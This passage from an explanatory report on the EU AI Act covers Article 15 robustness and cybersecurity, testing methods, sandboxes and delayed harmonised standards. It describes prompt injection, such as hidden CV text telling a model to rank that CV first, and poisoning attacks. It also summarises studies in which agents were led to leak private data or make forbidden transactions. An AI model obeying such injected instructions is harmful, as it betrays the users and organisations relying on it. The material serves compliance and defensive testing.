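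The right metric depends on the task. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that selects videos suitable for children. It should favour precision, because hiding a few harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may favour recall and accept some false alarms.

Providers must declare the metrics and levels of accuracy in the instructions for use. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, interprets "accuracy" in the Act as a set of quality measures, which fits this wording. The technical documentation must also give accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. But two providers may choose different metrics and test data, so a hospital that compares their declared figures may learn very little.

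### Faults and feedback loops

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing despite errors, faults, inconsistencies or unexpected conditions. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to such problems, whether they arise in the system or its environment, particularly when they result from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup and fail-safe plans. For example, a triage tool could pass patients to a nurse if a sensor stops working.

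Some systems keep learning after sale, and their own outputs can then distort what they learn. The appliedAI Institute describes a hiring tool that is biased against one group of applicants. Employers hire fewer people from that group, the provider retrains the tool on those hiring decisions, and the bias grows. Because they never find out how the rejected applicants would have performed, the new data cannot correct the bias. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible and mitigate any that remain.

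### The attacks that Article 15 lists

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker targets | Invented example |
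|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data | False records in a shared data set teach a fraud detector to ignore certain payments |
| Model poisoning | Pre-trained components | A downloaded model contains hidden behaviour that survives in the finished product |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | The inputs to the finished system | A change too small for a doctor to see makes a scan of a tumour look healthy to the software |
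| Confidentiality attacks | The secrecy of the data or the model | An outsider works out from the system's answers that a certain patient was in the training data |

The article also lists "model flaws" without explaining them. It does not mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, web page or e-mail that a language model will read. For example, a job applicant might add text to a CV that tells the model to rank that CV first. Prompt injection probably belongs with adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. An applicant has permission to submit a CV but not to steer the ranking, so treating the applicant as an "unauthorised" third party seems reasonable, though a lawyer could dispute this.

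### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the most detailed legal reading of the article in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They conclude that the robustness and cybersecurity duties both protect consistent performance, but against different causes of disruption. Robustness covers unintentional causes, such as a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, while cybersecurity covers deliberate interference.

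Machine-learning researchers call resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness", but the Act mostly treats it as cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission did not separate robustness from cybersecurity until its 2021 draft. Recital 27 still follows the older usage, as does *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis that describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to withstand people who deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards.

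The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity has practical consequences. Article 15(4) requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, for robustness, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. A provider that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can, under certain conditions, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its robustness requirements. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act includes accidents in its definition of cyber threats. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law but uses a narrower concept of cybersecurity.

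The required level of resilience also seems to differ, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that providers have more control over accidents than over attackers, which would justify a stricter duty for faults. This is only partly convincing, because a provider has no more control over a hospital's choice of scanner than over a hacker. They also read "as resilient as possible" as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness. Other provisions soften the duty. Providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art and balance the requirements against one another, and they may leave an acceptable residual risk.

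### Terms the Act leaves open

Nolte and colleagues find several other undefined terms, and offer working answers for some of them.

"Lifecycle" in Article 15 might mean only the time when people use the system, or it might also include design and development. The researchers think the word suggests that providers should consider Article 15 during design, even though its requirements do not formally bind a system still in the laboratory.

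"Consistent" performance could mean low variance, so that a metric such as accuracy stays close to its average over time. Some variation is unavoidable, and how much is tolerable depends on the context. A provider would also need a minimum level of performance, because a system that is wrong 40% of the time every month would still have low variance.

To identify "AI-specific vulnerabilities", the researchers propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. If the weakness disappears, it was specific to AI. A stolen administrator password would be just as dangerous after the swap, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. Hidden text in a CV that sways a language model would not affect a program that only checks for a required diploma, so that weakness is AI-specific. The researchers would similarly limit "model flaws" to those that let an attacker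 exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

They also stress that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. A system includes sensors, databases, user interfaces and software that processes inputs and outputs. They read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. Combining the results is difficult because components that work well on their own can still fail when used together. For example, a filter that removes suspicious text from CVs might also delete foreign characters and make the ranking less accurate for some applicants.

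The specific duty on feedback loops leaves another gap because it covers only systems that keep learning. A fixed model can also change the conditions it operates in. If a credit-scoring tool leads banks to refuse loans in one district, incomes there may fall and the model may become less accurate. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty of consistent performance still requires providers to deal with such effects.

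They mostly ask the people who write technical standards and Commission guidelines to define the terms, set the required levels and explain how to evaluate whole systems. They do not suggest figures, and they had no evidence from companies applying the article because it was too new.

### Testing on changed data

Because no system is robust to everything, Tamponi and colleagues recommend deciding before any test which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. They compare two image classifiers of broadly the same type. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six methods of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to see whether it still worked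 on a different population. Both teams compared the same metric before and after the change, but they tested different changes, so neither test could have replaced the other.

The simplest robustness test measures the drop in performance:

Drop = accuracy on ordinary test data − accuracy on changed data

Data for robustness tests may contain blurred images, misspelled words or records of patients from another country. For a CV-ranking tool, the provider could rewrite each CV in a different style without changing the facts and check whether the ranking changes. Benchmarks exist for some of these tests. WILDS, for example, tests models on data from new settings, such as other hospitals.

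A system whose accuracy drops only slightly can still be poor. A model that falls from 60% to 59% looks more robust than one that falls from 95% to 90%, but almost anyone would prefer the second. Providers should report accuracy both before and after the drop. Nolte and colleagues also warn of "robustness hacking", in which a developer picks the accuracy metric that makes the drop look smallest.

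### Worst-case accuracy

A test of average performance does not help much against someone who looks for the worst input. Researchers therefore set a limit on how far an attacker may change an input and count only the cases that survive every change within that limit:

Robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum taken over all changes δ whose size is at most ε

Here n is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct answer and f is the system. The bracket equals 1 if the system answers correctly and 0 otherwise. An input therefore scores 1 only if no permitted change makes the system answer incorrectly. For an image, ε might limit how much lighter or darker each pixel can become.

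Testers cannot try every possible change to an image, so they search for damaging ones. If their attacks cut accuracy from 96% to 70%, the true worst-case accuracy is at most 70%. It could be much lower, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

### Certified robustness

A certificate works from the other direction and proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter describe a method that works even for large neural networks. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a clear majority agree, a small change to the original input cannot overturn the vote. The guaranteed radius is:

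R = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that at least 90% of noisy copies of a scan are classified as "tumour" and at most 5% as "cyst". Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64, R = 0.25 × 2.93, or about 0.73. The answer stays "tumour" for any change to the scan smaller than R, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

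That guarantee is narrow. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.73 allows a change of only about 0.002 in each, or half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating the image slightly could easily exceed the radius. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Because the provider estimates the probabilities by sampling, the guarantee comes with a confidence level, and each prediction can take thousands of runs. Within these limits, however, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no search for weaknesses can do.

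### Penetration tests and red teaming

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They examine servers, accounts, network connections and the software around the model. In AI red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system behave in ways it should not, such as by getting a benefits chatbot to disclose another person's file. A system can pass one test and fail the other, because security measures such as encrypting servers do not stop a language model from following a hidden instruction.

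Providers can also test how a system handles accidents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, and checks that the provider can detect when incoming data starts to drift from the training data. It also lists chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause failures to see whether the rest of the system recovers.

A checklist on Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page separates items an assessor can simply tick off, such as whether a provider has a penetration test report, from those that need judgement, such as whether its robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. The second kind is much harder to assess. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be secure or the testers may have made little effort. Their report is informative only if it states how skilled they were, how long they worked, how many attempts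 they made and how much access they had.

### How many trials are enough

A provider may want to claim that its system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 failure-free trials, a provider can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%. Claiming a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, or about 4,700 trials in total if one fails.

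These trials must be independent and resemble real use. If scans of the same patient tend to fail together, the provider may learn little more from 3,000 scans of 100 patients than from one scan per patient. To support the claim separately for women, or for people with dark skin, the provider needs about 3,000 trials without a failure for each group.

The calculation covers random failure but not deliberate attack. Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail. A test with 3,000 random inputs has a 0.3% chance of including such an input, and for ordinary users the system is very reliable. But an attacker can search for a failing input. Once the attacker finds one, it may work every time, and other people can copy it. More random trials would hardly help, so the provider needs people or programs that search for failures, or a proof that covers all inputs of a certain kind.

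### How well recent systems resist attack

Image classifiers have improved slowly on this problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024) tested models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The best models classify nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the researchers' best model still classified 74% correctly, a record. They estimated from a small trial that human accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object.

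Language-model agents, which can read files, browse the web and take actions, are harder to protect because attackers can use any text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded, for example by getting agents to disclose private data or carry out forbidden financial transactions. The researchers then collected strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

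Published defences have often proved weaker than their original tests suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attacks had almost never succeeded against most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A provider that tests its system only against a fixed list of known attacks may therefore badly overestimate its security.

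Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, shows that repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. On a benchmark of strong prompt injections, a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of cases, and with a hundred, in about 63%. If every attempt had the same independent 5% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always have produced at least one success. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so an average rate can hide the weak ones. Newer models have since replaced this one, and the percentages may be out of date. Any declared success rate still depends on the number of attempts, so it means little unless that number is reported with it.

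### What "appropriate" can mean without a complete defence

The Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, not complete protection. Nolte and colleagues note that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each new defence. They conclude that the level is appropriate if it reflects the system's purpose and the state of the art and leaves an acceptable residual risk.

Those conditions can conflict. A provider might use the best defences available and still have an agent that a third of determined attackers can compromise. If that agent only drafts summaries for a caseworker who also reads the originals, the risk may be acceptable. If the agent can approve benefit payments alone, the risk probably is not acceptable, even if competitors' agents are equally weak.

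It therefore makes sense to judge the whole system and what a successful attack could achieve, not only how often attacks on the model succeed. Article 9 already prioritises safe design. A provider can deny an agent access to data it does not need, stop it from sending messages outside the organisation, and require a person to confirm any payment. The provider of a CV-ranking tool can remove text invisible to human readers and ensure that a high rank only leads to a recruiter reading the CV. These measures reduce the harm from a successful attack, although they do not make the model itself more resistant.

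Another useful measure is the effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Seven hours of work may deter a job applicant who wants a higher ranking, but it would not deter a gang that could steal millions from a bank.

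### Testing in real-world conditions

Laboratory tests miss problems that arise only in use, such as recruiters skimming the results. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before sale, but it regulates tests in real-world conditions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that calling a release a "beta" does not exempt it, because even free supply can count as placing a system on the market.

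Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems on real people before sale. It originally covered only Annex III systems, and the Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page sets out most of the conditions, which include the following.

- The provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority and registers the test.
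- The authority approves the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, but only where national law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere the provider has to wait for an authorisation.
- The test lasts no more than six months, which the provider can extend by another six if it notifies the authority first.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

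Tacit approval is a weak safeguard in countries whose authorities are new or short of staff. But the time limit is workable for many systems. A hospital that tries a diagnostic tool on 20 patients a day would reach 3,600 cases in six months, just enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% if there were no failures.

Participants in real-world tests must normally give free and informed consent after learning about the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience, according to Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. Law enforcement is exempt where asking for consent would defeat the test. Consent protects people but can distort the results. For example, job applicants who agree to let an experimental tool rank them may differ from those who refuse, and some may agree only because they fear they won't get the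 job if they refuse.

The new Article 60a covers products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery. Member states can decide whether to allow these tests. If they do, they must adopt a framework, notify it to the Commission before using it, and require a test plan that the provider agrees with the relevant authority. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, but not the rule that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Lawmakers may have left this rule out because some actions, such as a car swerving, cannot be undone. The omission makes the test plan more important, since these products can also do the most physical damage in a test.

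### Regulatory sandboxes

Providers can also develop and test a system for a limited time in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned, and may run it jointly with other countries. The Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. Smaller companies will get priority in the EU-level sandbox.

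Participation in a sandbox is voluntary. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include real-world tests. The authority gives guidance on risks and on whether the provider's measures work. Afterwards it writes a report that the provider can use as evidence in a conformity assessment. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for infringing the Act during the project, but it remains liable for any damage.

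The quality of sandboxes could vary. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that providers might deliberately choose the less demanding programmes. Common rules, which the Commission has to adopt, would help. The European Data Protection Supervisor commented on a draft of these rules in March (EDPS, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had also agreed principles for sandboxes in all fields, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

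Tamponi and colleagues see sandboxes as a useful complement to benchmarks, which can miss changes in data or setting. But they doubt that one general sandbox per country can serve every sector, and would prefer specialised ones. A sandbox team that knows credit scoring may not be much help to the maker of an exam-grading tool.

### Access to another company's model

Providers that build on another company's model need access to it for several of these tests. The most efficient searches for adversarial examples use the model's internal calculations, and even a simple test of outputs becomes unreliable if the supplier changes the model during the test.

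The written agreement between provider and supplier under Article 25(4) must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2024 text covered suppliers of systems, tools, services, components and processes, which left some room to argue that a model on its own fell outside it. The Omnibus added AI models to the list. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not extend to open general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the requirement would work for a model that thousands of companies download without ever contacting its developer.

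When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general chatbots will probably do so.

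Article 25(4) has no comparable list, so each agreement must settle the details. A careful provider would ask for a fixed version of the model, advance notice of changes, permission to run attacks against it, and the supplier's own security test results. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already carry out adversarial testing and protect their models against attack, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make those models robust against noisy or unfamiliar data. A company that puts such a model into a medical or recruitment product therefore has to test that robustness itself or pay someone else to do it.

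## Technical standards and their delay

Articles 9 and 15 leave providers to work out which risks are acceptable and what level of robustness is appropriate. Lawmakers expected harmonised standards to supply much of the missing detail. The first deadline was April 2025, but by late October 2026 only one standard was in place. It covers how a provider organises its work rather than how well its system has to perform.

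### How a harmonised standard comes about

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In February 2026, the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

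1. The Commission sends a request that sets out which legal requirements the standards must cover and by when.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text in JTC 21's working groups.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
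6. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in technical content, so its main form of control is to refuse to publish a finished standard's reference in the Official Journal.

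The Commission uses a list of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC for that final check. A standard should be consistent with EU law, avoid interpreting legal requirements, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and rely on tests that others can reproduce. Parliament or a member state can still object after the reference appears, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

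### What the presumption of conformity gives a provider

Under Article 40, authorities presume that a high-risk system that follows a referenced standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider does not have to prove from first principles that its method is good enough, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong.

The presumption of conformity starts only when the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, so a provider does not gain it by following a draft or a finished standard that the Commission has not yet referenced. It covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that follows a cybersecurity standard still has to show by other means that its training data are good enough. It also applies only to the AI Act, not to discrimination law.

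The Commission's reply slightly overstates the effect of referenced standards when it describes manufacturers that rely on them as "automatically deemed compliant". The presumption of conformity can be rebutted, and the Act lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the reasons a system may fail to comply.

Standards remain voluntary, but for most Annex III systems, proving compliance another way takes more work and gives less legal certainty. Without standards, providers of biometric systems must also use an outside assessor.

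### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Even then, it can do so only if the Official Journal lists no suitable standard and is unlikely to list one within a reasonable time.

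Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but providers are under more pressure to follow them because a provider that departs from one must justify that its own solution is at least as good. When the reference of a harmonised standard covering the same requirements is published in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

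The standards bodies have missed their deadlines, which meets one condition for adopting common specifications, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, since writing common specifications would require much the same experts and raise the same disagreements. But guidance gives no presumption of conformity, so it would be less useful to providers than common specifications.

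### Two missed deadlines and one standard

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request to match the adopted text and extended the deadline to August. According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found serious problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. That autumn, the technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work took two decisions to support JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

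EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN 18286* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. Publication alone had no legal effect under the Act. The Commission then referenced the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which applied from 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. That was nearly three and a half years after the original request.

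A presumption of conformity now exists for quality management, although the wording of Article 40 leaves some doubt. The article refers to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which is in Section 3. Read literally, the presumption does not cover that duty. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, wrote that the standard was meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and the Commission has also treated this as possible. The Digital Omnibus also added a sentence to Article 40 that mentions a presumption for both sections. The presumption therefore probably covers Article 17.

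### The other drafts

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave the stage of each draft on 10 July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Referenced in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
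| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, as part 1 of a "trust framework" | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public enquiry until 16 July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry finished; comments under review before a new vote |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission in July; public enquiry expected in September |

The list omits accuracy and robustness as well as conformity assessment, which all matter a great deal for testing. JTC 21 plans to cover accuracy and robustness in a second part of the trust framework, and one of its working groups is drafting a standard on conformity assessment. In late October, the European Parliament's research service still described everything except EN 18286 as under development.

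Danish Standards gave no publication dates for these drafts, but EN 18286 took four months to get from the close of its formal vote to the Official Journal. If the drafts take about as long, a standard would have to pass its vote by early August 2027 for its reference to be published there when the Annex III duties begin on 2 December. Providers would then have no time to apply it before the deadline. The standards for risk management and cybersecurity have a reasonable chance of being ready well before that, but those for accuracy and robustness look less likely to be.

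### What the standards ask of a provider

EN 18286 sets requirements and gives guidance for establishing, running and maintaining a quality management system. Article 17 lists what such a system must contain, including written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European consumer body ANEC, which helped draft the standard, says it turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. ANEC also mentions measures on human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

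A company could follow all of this and still sell a poor product. The maker of the hypothetical CV-ranking tool would have a documented procedure for testing for bias, a person responsible for it, and a record of each result. EN 18286 would help show that these arrangements satisfy Article 17, but not that a selection ratio of 0.93 is close enough to equal treatment.

The risk management draft is meant to turn the steps in Article 9 into a procedure that a provider can follow and an assessor can check. The cybersecurity draft has to provide a similar procedure for dealing with the attacks listed in Article 15. The conformity assessment standard covers how to check compliance.

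Public descriptions of the drafts mention no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum robust accuracy. Such figures would be difficult to set in standards that apply to every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in software that prioritises routine benefit claims could kill people in a diagnostic device. The standards will more likely describe how providers should choose a metric, set a threshold and justify it, as Article 9(8) also implies. For the CV tool, a standard could require a confidence interval, fresh CVs for every retest and written reasons for choosing 0.90, but it would probably leave the figure itself to the company.

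That approach is hard to reconcile with the Commission's criterion that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Two makers of similar recruitment tools could follow the same standard, set pass marks of 0.80 and 0.95, and both claim the presumption of conformity. A standard can make a weak threshold easier to spot by requiring the provider to write down its reasons. Whether it can also prevent one depends on how strictly it requires those reasons to be judged. Standards for a single technology or sector could go further, and the computer vision draft may be an early test of whether they do.

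### Why the existing international standards were not enough

The Commission examined whether an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could serve for Article 17 and rejected it, although adopting existing standards could have saved time. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and companies can be certified against it. The Commission cited "foundational differences" between the two texts in their approach to risk and the purpose of their management systems.

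ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. That effect can be good or bad, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The Act instead concerns harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects a few hundred qualified applicants a year, and none of them ever finds out. Employers are happy and nobody sues, so the provider could rank this risk low on its own register because it poses little danger to the company's objectives. Under Article 9, it is still a risk to fundamental rights that the provider has to reduce.

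This criticism has limits, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society. But the organisation still sets its own criteria, and the certificate covers how it manages AI, not a particular product.

The AI Act takes its idea of risk from product safety, as does the medical device standard ISO 14971, while the general ISO standards take theirs from corporate management. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, fits the Act poorly because it builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It also consists of guidance rather than requirements, so an assessor has little to check a provider against.

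A provider that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse many of its procedures for keeping records, training staff and reviewing incidents, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

Choosing a fairness metric, or deciding how much evidence is enough, is partly a decision about how to treat people, and critics doubt that private technical committees should make it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies prevailed in JTC 21 and that the public could not see whom its members represented or the minutes of their meetings.

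The facts about secrecy are mostly undisputed. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies. When participants use unminuted information from a meeting, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else attended or who those people work for. Even on the internal platform, the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert. A consultant may be working for a large AI company without the public or the Commission being able to tell.

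On industry's influence, the Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also admitted that it held no official statistics. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because a company that pays three engineers to draft full time can have more influence than ten volunteers who read the result. The Commission argued more convincingly that writing technical standards requires people who know how companies build these systems, and that many of them work in industry.

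Civil society has a real part in the work. The European Commission (2025) said that far more fundamental rights organisations and experts took part than in standards for other products. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help fund this participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these sums cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. They can comment and draft, but only the national standards bodies have a formal vote.

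Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but JTC 21 could still let a company's engineer take part and publish the engineer's employer. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

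That business model includes selling standards. DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 during its public enquiry. Some national bodies let people read drafts online for free during an enquiry, so the price need not prevent comments. However, a small firm that needs a full set of AI standards could have to pay a lot.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have weakened the case for treating harmonised standards as purely private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing several harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, that two non-profit organisations had requested from the Commission. It reasoned that people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

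The Commission holds that this right begins when a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, because the standard has no legal effect before then. On that reasoning, the public can now request EN 18286 from the Commission, but not the risk management draft. The Commission also says it must refuse access to drafts and minutes to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest applies.

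The Court has not decided that last point, as Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Court ruled on finished standards and did not consider agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's distinction is legally coherent, but it gives people a right to read the rules only after they can no longer change them.

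Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to make the process more open, and suggested several ways to do this. Neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC has to follow these suggestions.

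The Commission's review of standards before referencing them is a safeguard, but the delay makes it harder to use. If an inadequate standard arrives in autumn 2027, the Commission can reject it and leave providers without a standard weeks before their duties begin, or accept it and hope for a revision. Rejecting an inadequate standard would have been much easier in 2025.

Critics also face the difficulty that if a private committee doesn't set figures for acceptable error or bias in the standards, each provider will make that value judgement itself, with a financial interest in the answer and even less public scrutiny. A committee with published membership and minutes seems preferable. Common specifications would have a public body make the decision, but the Commission has so far shown little interest in making it.

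### Joint standards for products

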